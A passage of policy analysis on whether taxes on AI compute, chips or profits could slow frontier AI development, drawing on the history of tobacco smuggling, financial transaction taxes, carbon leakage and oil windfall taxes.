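In early 1994 Canada's federal government and five provinces cut cigarette taxes in those provinces by C$14 to C$21 a carton. Exports fell sharply and legal sales rose sharply, so the cut reduced smuggling. It probably also increased smoking. By 1999 cigarettes were cheaper in those five provinces than in the rest of the country, and people there bought more per person, although sales per person had been similar in 1981.

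Smuggling also made the earlier tax rises look more effective than they were. Using all legal sales, Gruber and colleagues estimated a price elasticity of −0.72. When they left out the eastern provinces in the years when smuggling was worst, the estimate shrank to −0.47, and household spending surveys gave −0.45. A 50% price rise would have seemed to cut smoking by 36%, when the true fall would have been about 24%. The records of a chip tax would overstate its effect in the same way if developers switched to untaxed chips.

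In 1999 Canada sued the cigarette maker RJR-Macdonald and related companies in an American court, claiming that they had conspired with smugglers. The court dismissed the case on a point of law, but tobacco companies later paid large settlements in Canada over the smuggling. A chip tax that exempted exports would create a similar opening for smugglers, because a chip could leave the country untaxed and be brought back in.

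### Australia kept raising its tax

Australia's duty reached A$1.53 a cigarette in March 2026, and another increase is scheduled for September, but receipts have collapsed. The table takes past receipts from Tobacco Reporter's *Australia Trying to Define Extent of Illicit Tobacco Crisis* and a federal budget projection from Tobacco Reporter's *NSW Premier Backs Review of Tobacco Excise Tax* (2026). It also includes a longer projection that the opposition Coalition published in August.

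| Financial year | Tobacco duty |
|---|---|
| 2019–20 | A$16.3 billion |
| 2022–23 | A$12.6 billion |
| 2024–25 | A$7.7 billion |
| 2025–26 (projected) | A$4.1 billion |
| 2029–30 (projected) | A$2 billion |

Some of the fall came from people quitting or switching to vaping, and officials disagree about how much of the rest was due to smuggling. The Australian Taxation Office put the illicit share at 25% for 2023–24 but warned that its method might be missing a lot. The ITEC Commissioner estimated 50% to 60% for the following year. In June 2026 the Australian Bureau of Statistics estimated from traces in wastewater that 80% of the nicotine consumed in 2025 was illicit, up from 12% in 2017.

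The 80% figure exaggerates the effect of the cigarette tax. Wastewater tests can't distinguish cigarettes from vapes, and nearly all Australian vapes are illicit because only pharmacies may sell them. The Coalition Taskforce to Tackle Illegal Tobacco's *The Illicit Tobacco Crisis in Australia* gives the bureau's estimate as 69% when its scope is closer to the commissioner's. The commissioner's estimate that smugglers evaded A$7.7 billion to A$11.8 billion of duty is probably too high as well, because it assumes that every buyer of a A$15 pack would otherwise have paid A$50.

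Gangs in Australia have fought over the illegal tobacco trade with arson, extortion and murder, and by November 2026 the fighting had led to more than 300 firebombings. In August the Coalition called for a tax cut of up to 80%, and the smaller One Nation party for 75%. Chris Minns, the Labor premier of New South Wales, also wanted lower taxes. The federal Labor government refused. Its assistant treasurer said the focus should be on enforcement, according to The Straits Times' *Australia rejects far-right call to slash cigarette taxes by 75%* (2026).

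If sellers had passed on all of an 80% tax cut, a A$50 pack of legal cigarettes would have cost about A$23, still more than the A$10 to A$20 charged for an illegal one. Many smokers might have paid a small premium to buy legally, and gangs would have had much less to fight over. But the government would have given up most of the tax's effect on smoking and still needed to police the illegal trade.

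Enforcement may have started to work. Officials have closed 1,300 shops, and border seizures are up 50% on a year earlier. HeadTopics' *Australia's Illicit Tobacco Market Shrinks After Years of Growth, Government Data Shows* reports an official estimate of 5,893 tonnes for the illicit market, down from 5,972, after five years of growth averaging 22.6% a year. The true figure could be as low as 4,453 tonnes. But a fall of about 1% is well within the uncertainty, and the commissioner used new data for this estimate, so the safest reading is that the market has stopped growing.

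### Britain kept its tax and improved enforcement

Britain has run a national strategy against illicit tobacco since 2000. *Outputs for April 2024 to March 2025* (2025), from the tax authority HMRC, reports that the share of duty lost fell from 16.9% in 2005–06 to 10.5% in 2023–24 for cigarettes, and from 65.2% to 22.9% for rolling tobacco. The charity Action on Smoking and Health (ASH) calculates that smokers bought 15.1 billion illicit cigarettes in 2000 and 1.9 billion in 2024–25, while prices more than tripled. Many people also gave up smoking, which shrank both the legal and illegal markets.

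The tobacco industry disputes these figures. Tobacco Reporter's *ASH Report Challenges UK’s Illicit Tobacco Market Numbers* (2026) compares HMRC's estimate that 12% of cigarettes were illicit in 2024–25 with the accountancy firm KPMG's estimate of 45% for 2025. Philip Morris International paid for KPMG's report, which also counts cigarettes that travellers bought legally abroad. A high estimate helps cigarette makers argue for lower taxes, while a low one helps ASH's case.

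Britain's long-term decline in smuggling looks solid, but its recent record is less reassuring. HMRC's estimates are far from certain. It first put the illicit share for 2022–23 at 6.9%, then revised it to 9.1%, and the share has risen in each of the two years since. The Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, points out in *Legal tobacco sales halve in four years as black market booms* that duty receipts have fallen from £10.4 billion to £7.9 billion since 2021, despite seven tax increases since 2020.

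The World Bank's *Confronting tobacco illicit trade*, which summarises country studies from 2019, concludes that higher taxes are not the main cause of smuggling. Countries with low taxes and prices tend to have more smuggling. According to the health organisation Vital Strategies, the studies found that corruption, weak regulation and informal sales networks appear to matter more.

That comparison doesn't show that a country can raise its tax without encouraging smuggling. Countries with honest customs officers and licensed shops can tax heavily because they can enforce the tax, so high taxes and low smuggling go together even if each tax rise encourages some smuggling. The World Bank's own account of Britain fits this. City A.M.'s *Campaigners clash over World Bank report into high tobacco taxes* reports that the Bank found that tax increases above inflation in the 1990s led to more illicit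 trade, and that illicit trade came back under control from 2001 to 2008, when increases were in line with inflation.

Australian researchers have a similar disagreement. Meciar, Puljević and Gartner (2026), in *Cutting the tobacco excise won’t stop the illegal trade*, accept that high taxes make untaxed sales profitable but argue that this incentive does not by itself cause the illegal trade. Edward Jegasothy and James Martin reply that the tax handed the market to criminals, who treat seizures as a business cost and easily replace jailed couriers.

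Both arguments are consistent with the smuggler's calculation. A duty of A$300 a carton makes smuggling very tempting, but a one-in-four chance of losing the carton and paying A$1,000 would remove the temptation. The highest workable rate therefore rises with enforcement, and a government can exceed it by raising the tax faster than it improves policing. Australia created the post of commissioner only in 2024, and its two most populous states have only recently begun licensing tobacco shops.

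### Chips are easier to trace, but people smuggle them anyway

AI chips should be easier to control than cigarettes. A few companies design nearly all of them, so a government could collect a tax at the first sale. Frontier developers also need huge data centres, which are hard to hide. Working from outside, Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre.

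But each chip is worth a lot for its weight. A 25% tax on a $40,000 accelerator would be $10,000. If the accelerator weighed 3 kilograms, the tax per kilogram would be about twice what Australia charges on tobacco.

Smugglers have already taken the risk of evading US export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they had moved computing power equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's AI compute, and roughly as much as xAI had at the time. In the largest case, employees of the manufacturer Supermicro allegedly diverted $2.5 billion of servers through a front company.

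Epoch AI reached its figure in two ways. It added up public allegations, which come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false claims and undetected cases, which gave a central estimate of 530,000. It also multiplied the likely number of Chinese resellers by the volume each handles, which gave a central estimate of 700,000. The first estimate depends heavily on a guess that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, which Epoch based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. An earlier estimate, by an analyst at ChinaTalk, was 452,000.

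Trade records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Location checks could make smuggling harder. In one method, a server in a known location sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't establish that the chip is farther away, because a busy network can also cause delays. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) notes that developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100s.

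The Chip Security Act would require American chip makers to build some form of location verification into their products before exporting them. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, and by July the Senate's annual defence bill was expected to include it (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). A tax office could compare the location data with a register of taxed chips and investigate any untaxed chip located in the country. The data would not show whether a chip was training a model or serving customers, so it would help enforce a tax on chips more than a tax on R&D compute.

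### A tax compared with a ban

Buyers pay smugglers under a ban because they can't get the chips legally. If the chips were taxed instead, buyers could get them legally, so smugglers would have to charge a premium smaller than the tax. The premiums that Chinese buyers have paid give a rough idea of whether that is possible.

In one of Epoch AI's smuggling cases, chips that originally cost $180 million sold for $230 million, a premium of 28%. In another, chips worth about $50 million sold for $103 million, a premium of 106%. The premiums include the smugglers' profits, so smuggling itself may cost less. They also come from a period of tight export controls. In January 2026 the United States began allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, which should reduce what buyers there will pay for smuggled chips of that quality.

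At the lower premium, smuggling a $40,000 chip would cost $11,200 on top of its price. If the penalty were twice the tax evaded, plus loss of the chip, these are the detection rates that would make evasion unprofitable:

| Tax rate | Tax saved per chip | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $10,000 | None, because smuggling costs more than the tax |
| 50% | $20,000 | 9% |
| 100% | $40,000 | 18% |
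| 300% | $120,000 | 27% |

A tax of tens of percent could therefore create an incentive to smuggle similar to that from the lower premiums under the export ban. A 300% tax, the rate that might delay a developer by a year, would create a much larger incentive. Enforcing it would require a detection rate slightly above the one Epoch assumes for smuggling to China, and in those cases investigators often discovered a shipment long after it had arrived.

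The tax would be harder to evade, though. Reselling restricted chips isn't illegal in China, so buyers there have little to fear from their own government. An American laboratory would have to hide untaxed chips from its auditors, its staff and a tax office that could ask for receipts for every chip in a data centre. A large developer would almost certainly get caught. Smaller companies would be less likely to get caught, but they matter less for slowing frontier AI.

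Renting servers abroad might also give a large developer a safer way to avoid the tax than smuggling chips. In March 2025 Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia servers there and take the models home (Fortune, 2025). US export rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips abroad. An American developer could do the same to avoid a tax on chips at home.

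## Preventing activity from moving abroad

A developer may be able to avoid a levy legally by renting servers in another country. Governments that tax finance and carbon have worried about the same response for decades. Sweden taxed share trading in the 1980s and lost much of it to London, while Britain has taxed share purchases for far longer and still collects the money. The main difference was what each country taxed. Choosing what to tax is awkward for an AI levy because developers can move the research that a slowdown has to reduce more easily than their sales to domestic customers.

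### Sweden taxed its stockbrokers

Sweden abolished a stamp duty on share purchases in 1979, but began taxing share trades again on 1 January 1984. The government wanted revenue, and the labour movement disliked how much bright young people earned from work it considered unproductive. Barr and Sellin, in *Throwing sand in the gears*, give these rates, which the buyer and the seller each paid:

| From | Shares | Bonds with at least five years to run |
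|---|---|---|
| January 1984 | 0.5% | None |
| July 1986 | 1% | None |
| January 1989 | 1% | 0.015% |
| April 1990 | 1% | None |
| January 1991 | 0.5% | None |
| December 1991 | None | None |

At its peak, Sweden's tax on share trading cost an investor SEK 2,000 to buy SEK 100,000 of shares and later sell them at the same price. But the tax applied to the services of Swedish brokers, so a foreign fund could usually avoid it by trading the same shares through a broker in London. *Transaction Taxes and the Behavior of the Swedish Stock Market* (Umlauf, 1993) found that after the rate doubled in 1986, 60% of trading in the 11 most active Swedish share classes moved to London.

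Campbell and Froot (1994), in *International Experiences with Securities Transaction Taxes*, followed a group of large American investors. These investors paid 68% of the official tax on their Swedish trades in 1987 but only 13% in 1990, although the rate hadn't changed. They traded Swedish shares about as often as before, so the tax had moved their trading out of Sweden but hardly reduced it. Swedish investors found it harder to trade elsewhere, because moving money offshore incurred a separate tax, and they were more likely to trade less.

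Trading took years to move abroad. Stockholm's share of trading in about a dozen large Swedish companies fell from 61% in 1988 to 52% in 1991, then recovered to 56% in the first year after repeal. Its share of trading in Ericsson, the most heavily traded company, was only 23% in 1989. A government that checked for relocation a few months after introducing a levy could easily miss it.

The tax on bonds failed faster, even though its rate was far lower. In the tax's first week, bond trading was about 85% below its summer 1987 average, and trading in bond and bill futures was down 98%. The finance ministry had expected the tax to raise SEK 1.5 billion a year, but it raised about SEK 50 million. Very little of this trading went abroad, because traders could avoid the tax more cheaply at home by switching to untaxed debentures, notes they could trade without a broker, and forward contracts that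 served nearly the same purpose as futures.

Politicians turned against the tax because its revenue was disappointing and they feared it raised the government's own borrowing costs. Barr and Sellin give other reasons for the repeal: smaller companies found it harder to raise money, Sweden was preparing to join the European single market, and the budget was balanced, so the government could afford to give up the revenue.

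### Britain and France taxed the share itself

British stamp duty is a tax on registering a change of ownership. Someone who buys shares in a British company through a New York broker still needs the company to recognise them as the owner, so they owe the tax. Campbell and Froot point out that foreign brokers were nearly perfect substitutes for Swedish ones, but that nothing is a perfect substitute for a share in Volvo. The American investors who avoided most of Sweden's tax paid close to the full 0.5% in Britain.

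Britain also had to block some ways of avoiding the tax. Investors can deposit British shares with a bank and trade receipts for them in the United States without registering each sale, so the government charged three times the normal rate when investors deposited shares this way. Even so, receipts accounted for 16% of trading in British shares in the second half of 1992, and futures and most options trades remained untaxed.

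Stamp duty survived, but it probably reduced trading. Campbell and Froot describe studies estimating that a 10% rise in trading costs eventually cut volume by 10% to 17%. Since stamp duty made up about half of those costs, the estimates imply that Britain had less than half the trading it would have had without the tax. But the estimates are shaky. One study started with 37 coefficients and only 83 observations, and none of the studies properly accounted for traders who switched to untaxed markets.

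France copied the British approach in August 2012, with a 0.2% tax on purchases of shares in French companies worth more than €1 billion. The tax applies wherever the purchase takes place, and since December 2012 it has also covered receipts issued abroad that represent French shares. The rate is now 0.4%.

Colliard and Hoffmann (2017), in *Financial Transaction Taxes, Market Composition, and Liquidity*, found that the French tax shifted shares from short-term to long-term investors. *The Impact of Financial Transaction Taxes on Stock Markets* (Eichfelder, Noack and Noth, 2022) reports that Colliard and Hoffmann also found that trading fell by about 20% in less liquid shares but had no significant lasting fall in the most liquid ones. Eichfelder and colleagues estimated a lasting fall in trading of only about 3% across all taxed shares. They noticed that investors had bought early to avoid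 the tax, which made the later drop look larger than it was.

Trading may have fallen further when France raised the rate from 0.3% to 0.4% in April 2025. AMAFI's *Financial Transaction Tax* (2025) reports that volumes in taxed French shares then fell below their level at the start of the year, while volumes in untaxed French shares rose. However, AMAFI represents the French financial industry, which wants lower taxes, and the increase came days before new American tariffs disrupted markets.

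The design of these taxes only partly explains their survival. AMF (2017), from the French financial regulator, called fears of relocation "overdone" because the tax applies regardless of where a trade takes place. But it also noted that 80% to 90% of share trading in France and Britain was exempt. The exemptions cover market makers and, in France, shares that investors buy and sell on the same day. Partly because of such exemptions, the French tax raised between €697 million and €964 million a year from 2013 to 2017, less than the €1.5 billion the government had expected. France kept its tax partly by exempting the traders most able to avoid it. An AI levy that exempted research for the same reason might last just as long, but it wouldn't slow frontier AI development.

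### How much carbon leaked

Economists measure carbon leakage as the rise in emissions abroad divided by the cut at home. If a country's policy cuts its own emissions by 100 million tonnes and causes an extra 14 million tonnes elsewhere, leakage is 14%.

Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion (2014) reviewed 25 modelling studies of carbon leakage in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage and Heavy Industry Competitiveness Losses?* Most estimates implied that higher emissions abroad would offset between 5% and 25% of the cuts made at home. Studies of what happened in Europe found much less leakage. Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, compared trade flows with the cost that the EU permit market imposed on each industry and found no evidence of leakage. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2022)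 studied multinational companies, which could shift work between their own sites, and found no move away from Europe between 2007 and 2014.

People disagree about why. One explanation is that moving a steelworks is expensive and companies value their existing workers, suppliers and customers. The other is that carbon costs in Europe were too low to really test whether companies would move. Permits cost less than €10 a tonne for much of the 2010s, and most manufacturers received theirs free. In Naegele and Zaklan's data, emissions cost companies less than 1% of what they spent on materials in the great majority of industries.

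Both explanations are probably partly right, and the existing studies can't separate them. Permits have usually cost more than €50 since 2021, which should provide a better test, but industry still gets many of them free. Russia's invasion of Ukraine also raised European gas prices so much that researchers will struggle to isolate the effect of carbon costs. One hint that mobility matters comes from Nicolas Koch and Houdou Basse Mama (2019), who found no general rise in foreign investment by German companies in the permit market, but did find one among a small group whose operations were easier to move.

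A government planning an AI levy can take little reassurance from this evidence. A 300% tax on compute would greatly increase a laboratory's costs, and the laboratory could move a research run to a data centre abroad as soon as one was available.

In economic models, leakage can also occur without anyone moving. When one country burns less oil, the world price falls and other countries burn more. This effect would largely not show up in studies of European trade. The same could happen with chips. Suppose manufacturers can make 100 units of chips this year and American laboratories would have bought 50. If a levy cuts their purchases to 40, the manufacturers can lower their prices until other customers buy the remaining 10. The American laboratories would slow down, but the world would have as much AI compute as before.

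### A charge at the border

The EU tries to prevent leakage with its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, which charges importers for the emissions from making certain goods abroad. It covers cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. From October 2023, importers had to report these emissions but not pay for them. The charge has applied since 1 January 2026.

The charge on imports rises as European producers lose their free permits, so that importers don't pay for emissions their European rivals can still emit for free. Suppose making a tonne of imported steel emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the EU benchmark is 1.4 tonnes, and permits cost €80. In 2026 the importer can subtract 97.5% of the benchmark, so it pays for 0.635 tonnes, or about €51. Once free permits end, it will pay for both tonnes, or €160. The importer can also deduct any carbon price the producer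 paid at home, which gives other governments a reason to collect that money themselves.

The first year can't show whether the charge prevents leakage. Importers don't start buying certificates for their 2026 imports until February 2027, and they have until the end of September 2027 to finish paying.

The design also has gaps. It doesn't help European companies that export to countries without a carbon price. Foreign producers can send their cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, which lowers the charge without lowering emissions. And a European carmaker that pays more for steel competes with imported cars that don't face the charge. In response, the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to extend the charge to about 180 products that contain a lot of steel or aluminium.

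### When another country hits back

A government can design a levy that companies can't avoid and still have to drop it because another government objects. In 2024 Canada passed a 3% tax on large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users. Companies couldn't have avoided it by moving their servers abroad, since it depended on where their users were. Canada's budget watchdog expected the tax to raise C$7.2 billion over five years. The first payments, covering revenue back to 2022, were due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax, and two days later Canada withdrew it.

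The withdrawal restarted the talks, but the United States still raised its tariff on many Canadian goods to 35% on 1 August. Later that month Trump threatened to raise tariffs on any country with a digital tax and limit its access to American chips. In December the US trade representative's office threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies in response to EU digital rules, and named the French AI developer Mistral as one possible target.

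American threats don't always make a country drop a tax. Britain kept its 2% digital services tax when it reached a trade deal with the United States in May 2025, and France still has one. Canada was unusually exposed because it sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States. Irwin and colleagues suggest that smaller countries could protect an AI tax by introducing it together, since the EU enforced its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition. But any country that hopes to build an AI industry would find the threat over chips harder to resist than a tariff.

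Retaliation mainly constrains countries whose levy would fall on American companies. If the United States taxed its own developers, its main problem would be them moving abroad.

### What an AI company could move

The bases for an AI levy differ widely in how easily a developer could escape them by going abroad:

| Base | How to avoid it from abroad | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity or data-centre capacity | Build or rent the next data centre elsewhere | Power supplies and construction time |
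| Chips sold in the country | Buy them through a foreign subsidiary | Export licences |
| R&D compute in the country | Run experiments on foreign servers | A shortage of servers to rent |
| Worldwide R&D compute of domestic companies | Move the company itself | Staff, investors and laws against re-registering abroad |
| Tokens sold to domestic users | Stop serving them | Lost sales |

Research compute is unusually mobile because researchers don't have to move with it. An engineer in San Francisco can start an experiment in a Norwegian data center as easily as in a Texan one. If compute abroad costs 20% more, any levy above 20% on domestic compute makes it cheaper to run new work abroad.

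A company can't move the data centres it has already built, but it can expand abroad instead of at home. If a developer's compute triples every year, two-thirds of what it will use next year isn't running yet, and it could put much of that in another country. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from ITIF, a think tank that opposes such taxes, notes that AI companies are already looking for sites abroad, including in Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates, as American politicians resist new data centres.

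The closest equivalent to stamp duty would be a levy on all the R&D compute a company controls, wherever the servers are. A developer could not avoid it by renting servers in Brazil. It could still move its headquarters, but American tax law already treats a company that re-registers abroad as American if its former shareholders keep at least 80% of it. A founder could avoid that rule by starting a new company abroad. Britain has a similar worry about where companies list, and in November 2025 it exempted shares in newly listed companies from stamp duty for three years.

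Enforcing a worldwide levy would depend on foreign records. An American tax office can demand that a company hand over its invoices from a Brazilian data centre, but it can't easily inspect the servers. Most of the world's leading AI chips come from American companies, so the United States could refuse export licences to data centres that won't report which developers use their servers.

### Taxing tokens where customers buy them

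Irwin and colleagues propose taxing tokens at the point of sale, so that providers couldn't avoid the tax by moving servers abroad. A provider would add a percentage to each bill and pay it to the government of the customer's country. If customers in Greece spend $1 billion on tokens, a 10% tax raises $100 million for Greece, whether the model runs in Texas or Norway. Countries without AI companies could therefore collect revenue too.

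The EU already charges value-added tax on digital services according to where the customer lives. Sellers generally establish this from evidence such as a billing address, bank details or an IP address. Some customers will disguise their location, but a large provider can't hide its sales to a whole country.

The token tax deliberately leaves research untaxed. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption, so a business that buys tokens to make its own products would pay nothing. They say this avoids distorting AI development. Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* prefers a tax on final use for much the same reason, and quotes economists who compare taxing AI computing with taxing steel during the industrial revolution. For anyone who wants a slowdown, this is an argument against the token tax, because a laboratory's tax bill would depend only on what it sold,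 wherever it ran its experiments.

A government could adapt the EU's border charge by requiring foreign developers to pay a levy on their R&D compute as a condition of selling there. Suppose a foreign developer spends $5 billion on untaxed R&D compute and earns 40% of its revenue in a country with a 100% levy. The country could charge it 40% of what a domestic developer would owe, or $2 billion, and subtract any similar levy it had paid elsewhere. If the developer refused to provide records, the tax office could use a high default estimate, as the EU can for imported steel.

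No government has tried this, and it would work only if the charge were smaller than the developer's profit in that country. If that profit were only $1.5 billion, the developer would stop selling there instead of paying. The charge would also miss a laboratory that used its best model only for its own research, or a state-backed developer that didn't need foreign customers. The United States might well regard it as another digital tax on American companies.

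### Would an American levy hand China the lead?

ITIF argues that a US tax on compute wouldn't slow AI worldwide and would only send investment elsewhere. Opponents of slowing AI often add that China would take the lead. That is a separate claim, because an American laboratory could escape the tax by moving its experiments to Brazil without the United States losing its lead to Brazil. American laboratories are very unlikely to move their research to China, because US export controls bar them from taking their best chips there.

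Few other countries could take over frontier research, which needs enormous numbers of chips, cheap and plentiful power, experienced researchers and investors willing to lose billions. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters and China about 15%, although its data covered only a small part of the total. Irwin and colleagues place France's Mistral and the Emirati company G42 in a second tier behind American and Chinese developers. The Emirates could host a lot of computing, but they need American chips, and American officials can attach conditions to the export licences.

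China is the exception because it has its own laboratories and a growing chip industry, and an American levy would not apply to them. Epoch AI has estimated that the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by about seven months on average. If Chinese progress continued at the same pace, a levy that delayed American developers by three months would leave them four months ahead, and a one-year delay would put them five months behind.

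That calculation probably overstates the danger, since Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to copy if those models arrived later. Nobody knows how much this would slow them, and they would depend less on American work as they caught up. The concern about China is therefore a weak objection to the small levies Congress has discussed, but a serious one to a levy large enough to delay frontier AI by a year, unless China adopted something similar.

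American export policy could increase or reduce the amount of AI development that a levy moves abroad. If a levy led American laboratories to buy fewer chips, manufacturers would look for other customers, and the United States already lets them sell some advanced chips to China. If the government taxed chips at home while approving more sales to China, it would be helping Chinese laboratories buy the chips that American laboratories had given up.

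## Taxing profits instead of activity

A levy on compute costs a developer money whether or not its research pays off. Governments have often preferred to tax the profits of industries that were doing unusually well, such as oil after a jump in prices. A tax on profits is a poor way to slow down the largest technology companies, even though their profits make them an obvious target. Economists have spent decades working out how to tax profits without discouraging investment, but a tax meant to slow AI development has to discourage it.

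### Why a tax on rent can leave investment alone

Economic rent is profit above the minimum investors need to fund a project. Suppose a company can spend $100 million today and receive $130 million in a year. Its investors could earn 10% elsewhere, so they need at least $110 million back. The other $20 million is rent, and the company would still go ahead if the government took most of it.

A cash-flow tax, which the economist E. Cary Brown described in 1948, takes only a share of the rent. At a rate of 50%, the government refunds half of the company's costs as it spends the money, then takes half of the receipts. The company puts in $50 million and keeps $65 million, so it still earns 30%. The government gets $65 million for its $50 million, which is $10 million more than it needed to earn 10%. That $10 million is half of the rent.

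Here is the return on three projects that each cost $100 million, under that tax and two others. Under the ordinary profits tax, the company can deduct the $100 million only when the receipts arrive, and it gets no allowance for the 10% return that investors need.

| Receipts | No tax | 50% cash-flow tax | 50% ordinary profits tax | 10% levy on receipts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $130 million | 30% | 30% | 15% | 17% |
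| $115 million | 15% | 15% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| $105 million | 5% | 5% | 2.5% | −5.5% |

Without a tax, investors choose the first two projects. They choose the same two under the cash-flow tax, and would even at a rate of 90%. Either of the other taxes makes them drop the second project.

### Failed projects and repeat windfall taxes

Real windfall taxes rarely refund the cost of failures. Suppose the first project has an even chance of bringing in $260 million or nothing, so it still averages $130 million. If the government takes half the profit when the project succeeds and refunds nothing when it fails, the company keeps either $180 million or nothing. That averages $90 million, which is less than the $100 million the company spent. The Tax Foundation makes this argument about oil companies, which accept bad years because they hope for very good ones.

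A surprise tax on profits can leave investment intact for a while, because a company can't undo a project it has already finished. The American Prospect argues that companies selling oil for $60 a barrel when they had expected $30 would pump just as much if the government taxed part of the difference. But it concedes they would probably spend less looking for new oil.

After a government surprises investors with a tax, they will factor in the chance of another. If investors in the $130 million project saw more than a 31% chance that the government would later take half of the receipts without refunding any costs, they would expect less than the $110 million they need.

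### The American oil tax that ignored costs

In 1980 Congress introduced a windfall tax as the government stopped controlling oil prices. Some companies had been selling oil from old wells for about $6 a barrel and could soon charge the world price. Congress wanted part of that gain without losing much production.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax of the 1980s* explains that the tax was really an excise. Producers paid a percentage of the difference between the selling price and a base price that had little to do with the cost of producing the oil. In 1980, a large company selling a barrel from an old field at the average world price of $32.37 would owe 70% of the amount above a base price of $12.81, or $13.69.

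If that barrel cost $20 to produce, the tax exceeded the $12.37 profit. A separate rule capped the tax at 90% of the profit, which left the company with $1.24. A 70% tax on profit would have left it with $3.71. Congress set lower rates for newly discovered oil to protect drilling.

Officials expected the tax to raise $393 billion by 1990, but it raised about $80 billion. Companies could deduct it from their taxable income, so the treasury's net gain was only about $38 billion. The forecasts had assumed that oil prices would keep rising, but prices fell to just over $10 a barrel in mid-1986, below the base prices, which rose with inflation. In 1987 the government collected $15 million instead of the forecast $52.5 billion. Congress repealed the tax in 1988.

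The Congressional Research Service estimates that the tax reduced domestic oil production by 1.2% to 4.8% from 1980 to 1986. Its summary puts the top of the range at 8%, but its annual figures come close to that only in 1980 and 1981. The range is wide because the researchers had to assume how strongly producers respond to price.

Rao (2018) measured that response in *Taxes and US Oil Production* by comparing Californian wells that faced different tax rates at the same time. A 10% fall in the price producers received after tax reduced production by 3% to 3.7%. If the same response held for a change as large as the $13.69 tax, the tax would cut output from an old well by 12% to 16%. Rao explains in an earlier draft of the paper that companies mostly pumped more slowly instead of closing wells, and that the study doesn't measure any fall in exploration. Producers knew the tax was temporary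 and could leave oil in the ground until it ended, so a permanent tax might have had less effect on existing wells.

The oil tax slowed production because companies owed more for every extra barrel. If Congress had let them deduct all their costs, the tax would have worked better as a tax on profits but slowed production less.

### Britain's two windfall taxes

Britain's Labour government imposed a one-off tax in 1997 on utilities that earlier governments had privatised, arguing that the companies had been sold too cheaply. The government valued each company at nine times its average annual profit in the first four years or so after the sale, subtracted the sale price and charged 23% of the difference. A company that had sold for £1 billion and then earned £200 million a year would have owed £184 million.

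The tax raised about £5.2 billion. It was no surprise when it became law, since Labour had campaigned on it. But the formula used only past profits and the original sale price, so a company could not reduce its bill by cancelling a new pipeline or power station.

The Energy Profits Levy, which Britain introduced in May 2022 after oil and gas prices soared, applies to continuing profits from North Sea production. These are its main rates:

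| From | Levy | Combined with other taxes on these profits | Extra investment allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 25% | 65% | 80% |
| January 2023 | 35% | 75% | 29% |
| November 2024 | 38% | 78% | None for most investment |

The first allowance let a company that invested £100 deduct £180 from the profits subject to the levy, saving it £45 in tax. Other tax relief could bring the total saving to about £91, so the company paid about £9 of the investment but kept 35% of the profits. A company could therefore gain from a project that lost money before tax.

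Even without the extra allowance, a profitable company can deduct most investment immediately. It recovers at least £78 of each £100 and pays 78% of the eventual profit, which is close to a cash-flow tax. In theory, the company should have about as much reason to invest as before.

Many producers say the levy has driven investment away. Harbour Energy blamed it for job cuts, and Apache cited it when announcing plans to stop North Sea production by the end of 2029. Britain's official budget forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, also expected the 2024 changes to reduce capital spending by about a quarter. A company without current profits must wait for its tax relief, and investors have good reason to expect the terms to change again after seeing three sets in under three years.

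But other things were pushing investment down too. North Sea production peaked in 1999, the remaining fields are expensive, energy prices fell after 2022, and the government elected in 2024 opposed licences for new fields. The levy probably discouraged some investment, but it overlapped with these other changes, so nobody can be confident how much.

In November 2022 official forecasters expected the levy to raise more than £40 billion over six years. It raised roughly £9 billion in its first three financial years, partly because prices fell. Under plans announced in November 2025, the levy will end by March 2030. The government will then take 35% of revenue above $90 a barrel for oil and 90p a therm for gas. Like the American tax, the new charge will not depend on production costs.

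### A good profits tax would send money to AI laboratories

A neutral tax on AI would have to refund part of each laboratory's spending until the laboratory made money. Under a 50% cash-flow tax, the government would have paid half of OpenAI's $5 billion bill for R&D compute in 2024, in return for half of the future proceeds. If the company was short of cash, the refund might have helped it buy more chips.

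An ordinary profits tax without refunds would discourage risky research, but it would collect little from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI if they are still unprofitable, as Ramzanali says. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic's public filing for its stock-market listing shows an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025 and a net loss of nearly $42 billion. About $34 billion of the net loss came from revaluing financing that could turn into shares, not from running the business.

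Anthropic may no longer be making those losses. It reported revenue of about $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, but most of that loss was another revaluation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company is profitable, citing positive cash flow of $3.9 billion over the same six months.

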